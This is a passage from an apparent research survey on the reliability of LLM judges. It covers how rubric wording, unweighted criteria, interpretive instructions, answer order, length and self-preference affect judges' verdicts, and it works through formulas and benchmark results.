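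Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, got a very different result with a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B, which graded answers to HealthBench's medical conversations. They trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of each criterion, without the conversation or the answer. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts, was between 0.80 and 0.88. Always guessing the same verdict would score 0.50.

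This result doesn't necessarily mean that the judge decided before reading the answer, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Most answers will fail a criterion that requires an exact dose, and most will pass one that requires a polite tone. A classifier could learn these differences even if every verdict were correct. To address this, Bagaria and colleagues ran a second experiment in which another small model reversed the meaning of 1,000 criteria while the answers stayed the same. The verdict flipped as expected for only 16.8% of the answers from one model and 32.2% of those from another.

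Nearly all of the verdicts that failed to flip were "not met" both times, and some of these may have been correct. If the original criterion is "Recommends clotting factor" and the reversed one is "Advises against clotting factor", a reply that doesn't mention clotting factor fails both. The judge was also poor at telling whether an answer met a criterion. When the team kept the criterion fixed and gave the judge one answer written to meet it and another written to violate it, the judge classified only about 60% of the answers as intended, while guessing would get 50%. A judge this inaccurate can't reliably change its verdict when the criterion changes. The low flip rates are therefore weak evidence about stronger judges such as GPT-4.1, but they are a good reason not to trust a small judge with a medical rubric.

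### Influence without control

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit to an answer preserves the quality being graded, and change its verdict when the edit alters that quality. Among the judges they compared, those steady enough to meet the first condition scored 0.945 for steadiness but only 0.319 for responsiveness.

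The same two conditions make sense for edits to criteria. Someone who writes criteria controls the verdict through their wording if changing their meaning changes the verdict and merely rephrasing them does not. Capable judges meet the first condition fairly well when the criteria are clear and consistent. GPT-4.1 did so when Jia and colleagues reversed the criteria. Capable judges do worse on the second condition. For example, Zhang's supposedly equivalent prompts more than doubled the share of answers that the judge called harmful.

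Much of the unintended change was in how strict the judges were. Zhang's judge called more answers harmful, the judges in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study accepted fewer wrong answers, and GPT-4.1 without reasoning declared more ties. In each case the judge may have ranked the answers much as before but changed the threshold between verdicts. The six models still ranked similarly under Zhang's 12 prompts, with an average rank correlation of 0.89. This distinction also helps explain why detailed rubrics seemed to do so little in the study by Murugadoss and colleagues, because its correlations would not change if a judge became uniformly harsher.

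The third view explains why most changes in verdict occur in close comparisons and contested categories such as copyright, but it explains less well what causes them. A judge that applied a criterion with good judgment would settle a doubtful case by considering the criterion's purpose, and could cite that purpose as a reason. A slight change in the prompt's phrasing is not a defensible reason to call an answer harmful. The definition of harm did not specify a threshold, and the judge set one based partly on wording that the prompt's author had thought irrelevant.

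## What judges do when a rubric does not settle the winner

A rubric can be incomplete about how to apply its criteria and also about how to combine them. In the second case, two graders can agree on every criterion, follow the rubric perfectly and still pick different winners. Such cases are a good test of the three views because the rubric doesn't determine the winner.

### A rubric that allows either answer to win

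*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* gives a small example. Someone asks, "How can I get to campus?" Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and adds that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Answer B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four pass-or-fail criteria and permits two weightings and any weighting between them.

| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
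|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.30 under the first weighting, but B wins by the same margin under the second. Either answer can therefore win under the rubric, even though everyone agrees on the criterion scores.

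To state this as a test, let xₖ be A's score on criterion k minus B's score, and let wₖ be the weight of that criterion. The weights can't be negative, and they add up to 1. A's lead over B is then

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

The rubric supports a win for A only if this lead is positive under every permitted weighting, and a win for B only if it is negative under every one. Checking the smallest and largest leads is enough. In the example they are −0.40 and 0.40, so the rubric supports neither answer.

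If t is the total weight of the two criteria that A meets, A's lead is t − (1 − t), or 2t − 1. The rubric's author could settle the case by requiring t to be at least 0.55, but would then be deciding that a choice of options and a mention of cost matter more than brevity and a firm recommendation.

Some rubrics list criteria without weights. If any positive weights are allowed, the test becomes the strict Pareto rule, under which an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. At the other extreme, HealthBench's points fix a single weighting, so comparing two scores always gives either a winner or an exact tie. The test applies only to weighted sums, so a veto, such as a rule that no unsafe answer may win, has to be written separately.

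### Judges that break an explicit rule

TradeoffBench, from the same team as the travel example, tests whether judges decline to name a winner when they should. It contains 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks, such as adding numbers or converting units. The five criteria are correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word, all of which a program can check. In one pair, both answers correctly state that 66 is larger than 11, but only A includes both required supporting facts and only B keeps to the nine-word limit.

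In the main test, the judges saw a list showing whether each criterion favoured answer A, answer B or neither, but not the answers themselves. The prompt included the strict Pareto rule and prohibited weights, priorities and majority voting. When the criteria conflicted, meaning each answer was better on at least one, the correct verdict was "underdetermined".

The six judges were open-weight models that gave their verdicts without reasoning first. All six were right on all 2,566 pairs with a clear winner and all 289 pairs with equal scores. The table shows how they judged the 1,345 conflicts.

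| Judge | Unsupported winners | Same answer chosen after A and B swapped places |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 (81%) | 176 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 (26%) | 72 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 (22%) | 165 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 (18%) | 62 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 (10%) | 102 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 (9%) | 0 |

Most of the unsupported choices didn't survive the swap. The 577 that did all favoured the answer that was better on more criteria, following the majority rule that the prompt had excluded. When each answer was better on the same number of criteria, no judge's choice survived. The 577 choices cover only 282 different pairs, because several judges often chose the same way on the same pair, so they are less evidence than they seem.

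The team calls this "silent value completion", meaning that a judge picks a winner without stating the extra premise that choice requires. But the list didn't name the criteria, so a judge that had learned to put correctness before brevity couldn't have applied that preference, and counting was almost the only way left to pick a winner. The result is good evidence that these judges broke a rule about combining criteria, but it is little evidence of which criteria they favor.

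A more ordinary prompt gave the judges the question, the rubric and both answers, asked which answer was better overall, and allowed a tie. The six judges named a winner in 97% to 100% of 849 conflicts. Naming a winner was allowed, since this prompt did not require them to abstain. But the prompt is closer to how developers use judges, and the verdicts do not show which winners the rubric supports.

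The choices also didn't fit a stable set of hidden weights. In a separate batch of 895 conflicts, the team had to discard between 13% and 32% of a judge's choices before any fixed weighting could explain the rest. As with schematic adherence, a poor fit doesn't prove that a judge ignored the criteria. But there was less reason for the weights to change here, because the criteria and the kinds of task stayed the same.

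### What reasoning changes

Reasoning almost eliminated unsupported winners. Three models (Qwen3-8B, EXAONE-4.0-32B and Qwen3.8-27B) judged all 180 possible patterns of conflict on five criteria, in both orders, with three notations and three random seeds, for a total of 9,720 judgments. The models named 2,075 unsupported winners with reasoning switched off and 2 with it switched on. With reasoning on, they got every clear case right, so they weren't abstaining every time. In one of the two remaining cases, EXAONE's response noted that the criteria split four to one, then named the option favored by four as the winner.

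GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI reasoning model, consistently declined to name a winner only when it had a written rule to follow. It judged the full text of 200 pairs from TradeoffBench on which the criteria conflicted, each in both orders. With the Pareto rule in the prompt, it named no winner in any of the 400 trials. Another prompt didn't specify how to trade the criteria off. It asked for a comparison on each criterion and an overall assessment, and it allowed "underdetermined" as an answer. With this prompt, GPT-6.1-sol reported a conflict between the criteria in all 400 trials but still named a winner in 176. In 119 of those, or 29.8% of all 400 trials, it gave no premise that would justify the choice.

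| Criteria favouring each answer | Trials in which GPT-6.1-sol named a winner |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 8 of 148 (5%) |
| 2 to 2 | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| 2 to 1 | 103 of 156 (66%) |
| 3 to 2 | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| 3 to 1 | 35 of 42 (83%) |
| 4 to 1 | 23 of 24 (96%) |

When one answer had more criteria in its favour and GPT-6.1-sol named a winner, it always chose that answer. This time the criteria had names, so the model could have ranked them by importance. Counting them equally is a defensible default, but it gives including one required word the same weight as getting the sum right.

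The premises may be missing partly because the prompt allowed an explanation but did not require one. GPT-6.1-sol stated premises more often when judging real answers from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. It named a winner in 36 of the 37 conflicts it reported, and it stated a premise in 29 of those 36.

### Whose criterion scores count

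MultiPref's raters also gave an overall preference, so the team could test the Pareto rule without a judge model. They applied the rule to each rater's own criterion scores and compared the result with that rater's overall preference. The two differed in 16 of 2,707 comparisons (0.6%). When the team replaced the rater's criterion scores with the average of the other three raters' scores, they differed in 780 (28.8%). Using the scores of just one other rater had a similar effect, so averaging didn't cause the increase.

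The rule was the same in both conditions and a computer applied it without error, so the large difference came from how people had applied the criteria. But the 0.6% may overstate how decisive the criterion scores were, because a rater who had already chosen a favourite could have adjusted the scores to match, as Sadler's teachers did.

A judge model that scores the criteria itself is in much the same position as the other raters. On 23 of the MultiPref pairs, all four people agreed which answer was better on each criterion, but the criteria favored different answers. GPT-6.1-sol judged these pairs with the Pareto rule in its prompt. By the people's ratings it should have named no winner, but it named one in 16 of 45 valid trials. In all 16, it had scored the criteria differently from the people and its own scores did not conflict, so it had followed the rule correctly.

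### Rules that judges read differently

Rules can also be hard to apply, because terms with open texture leave some cases in doubt. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how often judge models disagree about a single rule. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in 2023. One reads, "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment." Five open-weight models then decided whether chatbot responses in real conversations complied with each rule.

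The team measured disagreement by entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of the five judges that gave verdict y, either yes or no. D is 0 if all five agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two.

For 20 of the 56 rules, the judges disagreed in more than half of the conversations. They disagreed most often, in 94% of conversations, about a rule that a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination.

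The adaptation probably caused some of this. Anthropic had written the rules for choosing the better of two responses, and a model can often tell which one shows more respect for equality. The rule is much less clear as a requirement for every response. For example, a judge has to decide whether a reply about a spreadsheet formula breaks the rule by not mentioning equality.

#### Instructions about how to interpret a rule

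He et al. tried to reduce the disagreement by giving the models 12 interpretive instructions, adapted from the principles American judges use to read statutes. A "narrow" instruction was to apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose. A "broad" one was to apply the rule in whatever way best served that purpose. Others were to treat any list as complete, or to assume that every word adds something. The table shows the average disagreement among the five models over 5,000 conversations, for the five rules on which they had disagreed most.

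| What the response must do | No instruction | Most effective instruction | Least effective instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Minimise unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

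For each rule, even the most effective of the 12 instructions, chosen after seeing the results, removed only a quarter to a third of the disagreement. No instruction worked best for every rule. The broad-reading instruction lowered disagreement to 0.40 on the rule about assumptions but left it at 0.66 on the rule about human control. We would expect this from Kant's regress, since the judge has to apply the instruction too.

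The five models disagreed more about the equality rule than about any other rule. But Qwen2.5-32B's own verdicts on it barely changed under different interpretive instructions, with disagreement between them reaching only 0.03, among the lowest for any rule. Qwen2.5-32B seems to have had a firm interpretation of the rule that the other models didn't share.

#### Rewriting the rule

He and colleagues also trained a small model to rewrite rules. They tested it with a single judge, Qwen2.5-32B, and measured how much the judge's verdicts differed across the 12 instructions. For five rules, disagreement fell from 0.27–0.41 before rewriting to 0.02–0.10 after. This drop is much larger than the one from the instructions, but the two aren't comparable because the rewriting test didn't check whether different models agreed with each other.

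Some of the rewritten rules are also less demanding. One originally required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the new version only forbids promoting or condoning them. A soup recipe clearly complies with the new version but arguably breaks the old one, so a judge would have to grade it very differently under each. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions still saw no substantial change in meaning.

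Another method, which prompted a model for revisions without training it, failed badly when it turned a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity into a requirement that the response include an original song or rhyme promoting safety. The method selected revisions for low disagreement between judges, who can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song, and that measure did not penalise revisions that changed a rule's subject.

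Relying on agreement can also mislead developers who are choosing a judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) finds that an ambiguous criterion can make more than one rating correct, and that this affects which judge ranks best. If a reply could reasonably pass or fail and the human rater failed it, a judge that passes it will look mistaken.

### Human graders fill the same gaps

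Human graders also resolve conflicts between criteria without explaining how, so it may seem unfair to blame judge models for this. MultiPref has 23 pairs where all four raters agreed about the direction of every criterion and the criteria conflicted. On 7 of these pairs, some raters preferred one answer overall and others preferred the other. This never happened on the pairs where the agreed scores gave a clear winner or a tie. The raters were evidently weighing the criteria differently, and the dataset doesn't record how.

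Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, looked for the same thing in two large datasets of human choices that developers use to train models. They took 21 principles, such as avoiding harm and being helpful, and had GPT-4o determine which of two answers each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. When every principle that favoured an answer favoured the same one, annotators still chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in the second.

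Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too harsh, because the annotators had never seen the 21 principles and may have had good reasons that weren't among them. GPT-4o went against the principles less than 1% of the time, but it had also decided what the principles favoured. The finding about conflicts between principles is more useful. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) draws the natural conclusion that if annotators keep choosing helpfulness over a competing principle, helpfulness has priority in practice, even if the official list doesn't rank it higher.

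Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, accept that people and institutions settle ambiguous terms all the time, and that models often have to settle on one reading to be useful. They argue that models differ in three ways. Many people ask the same system, so its reading spreads widely. People tend to take a model's confident answer as final, but treat another person's answer as something to think about. Institutions such as courts, unlike models, have known procedures and named authors, so people can challenge their decisions.

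The point about scale seems the most convincing for grading. If 50 people grade with different unstated weights, their disagreement suggests that the rubric is unclear. A single judge model could apply the same unstated weights to 10,000 answers, and its consistency would hide the problem. The point about procedures is weaker here, because paid annotators seldom have to defend their choices either. Replacing judge models with unsupervised annotators would therefore not make the trade-offs more explicit, though it might make it easier to notice that the rubric omits them.

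### What each view can claim

If learned judgment has replaced stated criteria, judges should easily name a winner when the rubric doesn't provide one, and under ordinary prompts they almost always did. The different readings of the equality rule also fit this view. But on TradeoffBench, judges mostly chose by counting criteria, often combined with a preference for whichever answer came first. Counting gives a required word the same weight as a correct answer, which doesn't show much judgment. The results on MultiPref fit the view better, because GPT-6.1-sol usually gave a reason for putting one criterion above another.

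The results give some support to the view that rubrics are formal specifications, at least when combining scores, because reasoning models can follow a stated rule almost without error. The Pareto rule takes only a few lines of code, so a developer could leave this step to an ordinary program and use the judge only to score the criteria. The 28.8% disagreement arose in the scoring, and no rule for combining scores could have prevented it.

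On the third view, a competent judge should recognise when a rubric allows either verdict. GPT-6.1-sol did this in 220 of the 400 TradeoffBench trials that had no rule, by answering "underdetermined". It was less careful in the other 180, where a judge with good judgment would at least have said what decided the verdict. This view explains the experiments on legal interpretation better than its rivals do. In those experiments, instructions narrowed the range of verdicts without settling them, and the rewrites that came closest to settling them sometimes did so by changing the question.

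### The cost of declaring every trade-off

A developer could require judges to name a winner only when the rubric supports one. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* estimates how often this would leave a comparison undecided, using HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared chatbots on four criteria (task performance, communication style, interaction, and trust and safety) and also chose an overall winner. The strict Pareto rule produced a winner in 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons and left the rest undecided. Where both gave a winner, the rule's result differed from the person's overall choice in only 0.9% of cases.

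The developer could decide more of the comparisons by limiting the weights each criterion can have, but stricter limits add decisions that are wrong more often. If each of the four criteria must weigh between 0.20 and 0.40, an answer that is better on three always beats one that is better on the fourth, because the three together weigh at least 0.60. This rule decided another 756 comparisons, or 2.5% of the total, with an error rate of 3.9%. Equal weights would decide everything except exact ties, raising the share of comparisons decided to 87.8%. Among the comparisons that only equal weights could decide, the result contradicted the person's choice about 13% of the time.

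Someone also has to choose the weights. A developer who cares about safety could set a minimum weight of 0.10 for every criterion, with a maximum of 0.55 for safety and 0.40 for each of the other three. Of the 756 extra comparisons, the 238 in which only safety favoured the losing answer would then become undecided again. A person could review them, but that would take time, and the reviewer would have no rule for weighing safety against the other criteria.

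Asking people for their weights might be difficult, so the team tried to infer them from choices. For each of 80 MultiPref raters, they used up to four earlier choices between answers with conflicting scores to narrow the range of possible weights. For two raters, no fixed weights fitted even those few choices. The inferred weights decided 110 more comparisons across the group. The rater had expressed an overall preference in 106 of these, and the weights contradicted it in 16.

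## Whether position, length and self-preference are hidden criteria or errors

Judge models also respond to features that their rubrics don't mention. The biases of this kind that researchers have measured most are position bias, verbosity bias and self-preference. A judge with position bias favours an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. A judge with verbosity bias favours longer answers more than their quality warrants, and one with self-preference does the same for its own outputs.

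A bias like this could be an unstated criterion, such as those Sadler's teachers relied on when they adjusted their marks, but only if someone could give the favoured feature as a reason for a better grade. If nobody could, the judge is failing to apply the criteria in its prompt. The bias could also be an artefact of a measure that counts good grading as favouritism or random variation as a preference.

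### Position bias and the swap test

The usual check for position bias is the swap test, which runs each comparison in both orders. If the judge responds only to the answers themselves, the same answer wins both times. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that in studies from 2024 and 2025, swapping the answers changed 25% to 50% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

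The swap test gives two measures. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes. Position bias is

|P(first wins) − 0.5|

where P(first wins) is how often the answer in first place wins, counting both orders. It is 0 if each position wins equally often and 0.5 if the same position always wins.

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues audited 21 judges from nine providers on 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench. Position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The table lists some of the judges for which the team also measured flips. Its last column covers JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct.

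| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Kimi K2.5 has almost no position bias, yet nearly a tenth of its verdicts flip. This is possible because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Let f₁ be the share of pairs on which the first position wins in both orders, and f₂ the share on which the second position does. On every other pair the same answer wins twice, once from each position. If there are no ties, then

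flip rate = f₁ + f₂

position bias = |f₁ − f₂| / 2

A judge that favours the first position on 5 pairs in 100 and the second position on another 5 has a flip rate of 10% and a position bias of zero.

By these formulas, position bias can't exceed half the flip rate, but the figures reported for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B are above that limit. The audit probably treated ties or the scale differently. For example, if ties count as a loss for both positions, a judge that declares many ties will seem biased even if it treats the positions alike. The exact size of each judge's bias is therefore uncertain, but the gap between the best and worst judges is too large for such differences to explain.

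Some flips are noise of the kind that Yorke found by rerunning an unchanged prompt. Norman and colleagues ran Kimi K2.5 three times on the same comparisons, and 95.7% of its verdicts matched the majority of the three. This implies that two identical runs disagreed on roughly 9% of pairs, nearly as many as flipped when the answers changed places, so most of Kimi's flips could be noise. For Qwen 3 8B, identical runs disagreed on only about 1% of pairs, so nearly all its flips come from the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the audit and also the most biased, so a developer could not have detected its bias just by rerunning the same comparisons.

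Position seems to matter most when a judge can't tell which answer is better. On JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right more than 95% of the time, and reversing the answer order changed their verdicts even less often than on MT-Bench. Qwen 3 8B was right about 65% of the time, and its verdicts changed twice as often. The judges' reasoning was switched off or limited, so the same models may do better in ordinary use.

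#### When flips can't be indecision

Older and smaller judges can be much more sensitive to the order of the answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four open-weight model families of 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Swapping the answers reversed 55.4% of verdicts across the four families and 78.8% for Gemma 2.

Simple arithmetic shows that indecision can't explain these rates. Suppose a judge ignores order but is unsure, and picks answer A with probability p each time. It picks different answers in the two runs with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. Now suppose that it ignores the answers and picks whichever comes first with probability q. It then names different answers whenever it picks the same position twice, which has the probability

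q² + (1 − q)²

This rate is always at least 50%. A rate of 78.8% would require q to be about 0.88, so under these assumptions Gemma 2 picked the first answer about seven times out of eight, regardless of its content. A real judge presumably responds to both order and content, but a rate above 50% means that order must have some effect.

#### Separating preference from order

Running both orders also allows a correction for the effect of position. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) does this with log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that the judge picks answer A. If s is the judge's preference for A and b is the advantage of coming first, the log-odds are s + b when A comes first and s − b when A comes second.

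Suppose the judge picks A with probability 0.9 when A comes first and 0.6 when A comes second. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41. Their average is s = 1.30, so without the order effect the judge would pick A with probability 0.79. Half their difference is b = 0.90, so between two equally good answers the judge would pick the first with probability 0.71. If we only test with A first, we get only the sum s + b and can't tell how much of the preference comes from the answer.

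Most judges return a verdict and not a probability, so researchers have to estimate b from many pairs and assume that order affects every pair equally. The more common correction is to call a pair a tie if the verdict changes when the order is reversed. This is safe, but Awuni and colleagues point out that it throws away any real preference the judge had on that pair.

#### Position effects inside a rubric

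Position bias could also arise when a judge grades one answer at a time, because a judge with a five-point rubric chooses among five descriptions that appear in some order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave six open-weight judges the same rubrics with the descriptions in ten different orders, so that each score appeared twice in every position. Without position bias, a judge would choose each position 20% of the time.

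On summaries of news articles, Gemma-3-27B chose the last description 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite bias, choosing the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time. Since the prompts were identical, the direction of the bias must come from the model.

When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, moving a criterion to a different place in the list also changed its average score by as much as 0.80 points out of 5.

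These shifts can change which answer ranks first. The team ranked four answers to each prompt, once with the descriptions in their normal order and once with scores averaged over the ten orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Some of these changes may come from breaking ties, because answers often get the same whole-number score but seldom the same average. GPT-OSS-120B had the least position bias but still changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts.

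Xu and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by changing the prompt. Telling judges to ignore the order of the descriptions lowered it by only 1%, and writing the descriptions as a paragraph instead of a list raised it by 21%. Adding two worked reference points, one for each end of the scale, lowered it by about a third, so examples helped more than an explicit rule. Averaging over different orders worked better. Averaging over three orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with human raters that ten orders gave, while repeating one order ten times gave only 8%.

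#### Whether order could be a criterion

The order in which answers appear isn't a property of either answer, so nobody could defend it as a criterion. Judge models may have learned that people often list the best option first, as search engines do. That would be a sensible guess about an ordinary list, but a swap test presents each answer in both positions, so position carries no information about which is better.

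Position bias is therefore an error in applying the criteria, apart from the flips that are only noise. Neither explicit criteria nor an instruction to ignore order removes it. It is much smaller in the strongest judges, and evaluators can cancel most of its effect on average scores by varying the order.

### Length and completeness

Length is harder to classify because it is a property of the answer and is sometimes relevant to its quality. In the haemophilia example, telling the clinician to call for help would have made the reply longer and much better, while repeating the advice about fluids would have made it longer and slightly worse.

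Researchers often measure verbosity bias by correlating the difference in two answers' lengths with the judge's verdict. A positive correlation means that the longer answer tends to win. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) gave reason to worry about this sort of influence when they found, in *Style Outweighs Substance*, that judge models put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety.

In their 2026 audit, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts. The highest correlation among the 21 judges was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5.4's was 0.0018. Even for GPT-4o-mini, differences in length explained only about 0.01% of the variation in verdicts (the square of the correlation).

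These values are surprisingly low. With 2,391 pairs, two unrelated quantities would typically have a correlation of around 0.02 by chance. Longer answers are often more complete, so we would expect even a fair judge to prefer them a little. The low values may partly come from how the audit measured length and verdicts. Opposite tendencies could also cancel out, as they do with position. A judge that preferred long answers to essay questions and short answers to arithmetic questions might show no correlation overall.

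Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from their result, since they used one benchmark and one judge prompt. The result is good evidence that length no longer dominates verdicts in ordinary pairwise comparisons, but weaker evidence that judges have stopped rewarding padding.

#### Length-controlled win rates

Some benchmarks try to remove the effect of length from their scores. AlpacaEval, which compares models' answers to everyday instructions with those of a baseline model, does this with a method that Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. In simplified form, the method fits the equation

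log(P / (1 − P)) = s + c × d

where P is the probability that the model beats the baseline, s is its advantage apart from length, d is how much longer its answer is, and c is how strongly verdicts follow length. The length-controlled win rate is the value of P when d is 0. It estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The full method also allows for the difficulty of each instruction.

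Suppose a model's answers are the same length as the baseline's on half the prompts (d = 0) and much longer on the other half (d = 1). It wins 50% of the equal-length comparisons and 75% of the others, for an overall win rate of 62.5%. The equation fits these rates exactly if s = 0 and c = 1.10, so the length-controlled win rate is 50%, and the correction removes the model's whole advantage.

If the longer answers were full of padding, a length-controlled win rate of 50% is right. But if they won because they included safety warnings that the baseline left out, the lengths and verdicts would be the same, so the rate would still be 50%, which would be too low. The equation can't distinguish the two cases because it doesn't include the content of the extra words.

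A better test would change length and content separately. A researcher could restate every point in an answer without adding anything, then check whether the judge scores the longer version higher. They could also replace a redundant sentence with a necessary warning of the same length and check whether the score rises. If the judge is rewarding completeness, only the warning should raise the score. Chen, Chen and colleagues set two conditions for a valid judge, and this test applies them to length.

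#### When the rubric rewards length

A preference for length can be an unstated criterion if the judge uses length as a sign of completeness, which most people would accept as a reason for a better grade. It is an error when the judge rewards padding, and an artefact when researchers count every win by a longer answer as bias.

Explicit criteria help to show whether a judge's preference for length is a criterion or an error. The criterion "Mentions fluid resuscitation" awards the same points whether the reply does so in five words or fifty, while a 12-word limit makes brevity count. But a checklist can also introduce a preference for length. If a rubric awards points for 20 facts and deducts nothing for irrelevant ones, a model can raise its score by listing as many facts as possible. A judge that applied this rubric perfectly would favour long answers, and the rubric's author would be at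 fault.

### Self-preference and answer quality

A judge that often picks its own answers may be right, because a strong model tends to write good answers. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 questions, and its own are better on 70 of them. If it picks its own answer 70 times, there is no evidence of bias.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the bias into two parts:

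bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − r)

Here a is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better, u is how often it picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and r is how often it picks its own answer when that answer is better. The first product is the share of all questions on which the judge wrongly picks its own answer, and the second is the share on which it wrongly rejects it. If the judge above picks its own answer on 63 of the 70 questions where it is better and on 12 of the other 30, then r = 0.9 and u = 0.4. The bias is 0.12 − 0.07, or 0.05. The judge picks its own answer only five times too often overall because its 7 wrongful rejections partly offset its 12 wrongful picks.

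Using this formula requires knowing which answer is better. For mathematics and code, a program can check. For open-ended answers, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's verdicts with "gold" judgments that stand in for the answers' true quality, so it separates self-preference from quality only as reliably as those judgments allow.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead looked for pairs of equally good answers, where a judge has no obvious reason to prefer its own. Two other models, versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored answers from 20 models to 100 questions. A pair counted as equal if the average scores differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10. However, the two models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, so some of the "equal" pairs were probably not equal. Yang and colleagues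 found that more capable models often favored their own answers no less than weaker models did, and sometimes more.

#### Wrong answers by the judge and by other models

The rate at which a judge picks its own wrong answers is hard to interpret, even with a perfect answer key. The judge got these questions wrong, so it may not know enough to grade answers to them. If it guessed, it would pick its own wrong answer half the time without favouring itself.

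To test this, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and left the competing answer unchanged. If the judge supports the other model's mistake just as strongly, its support for its own mistake isn't self-preference. They applied this baseline to the methods of four earlier studies. For open-ended tasks, "wrong" meant that other models had judged the answer inferior. The table shows the average probability of a vote for the inferior answer.

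| Judge and task | Judge's own inferior answer | Other models' inferior answers | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, knowledge questions (MMLU) | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, knowledge questions (MMLU) | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, everyday instructions (AlpacaEval) | 39.1% | 32.3% | +6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge questions (MMLU) | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
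| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

On average, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by the earlier methods remained after subtracting the baseline. Most of it was therefore an artefact of judges being bad at grading questions they couldn't answer, whoever had written the answers. One of the four studies was the best-known early work on the subject, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), which linked self-preference to models' ability to recognise their own summaries. On those summaries, GPT-4 supported its own inferior ones less than it supported other models' inferior ones.

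The 10.4% is an average over very different results, though, with judges that disfavoured their own mistakes offsetting judges with a clear preference. Qwen2.5 72B kept about 31% of its measured self-preference on the knowledge questions, and larger models generally kept more than smaller ones. Most of the judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is better evidence about how to measure self-preference than about how much current judges have.

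#### Blind grading and labels

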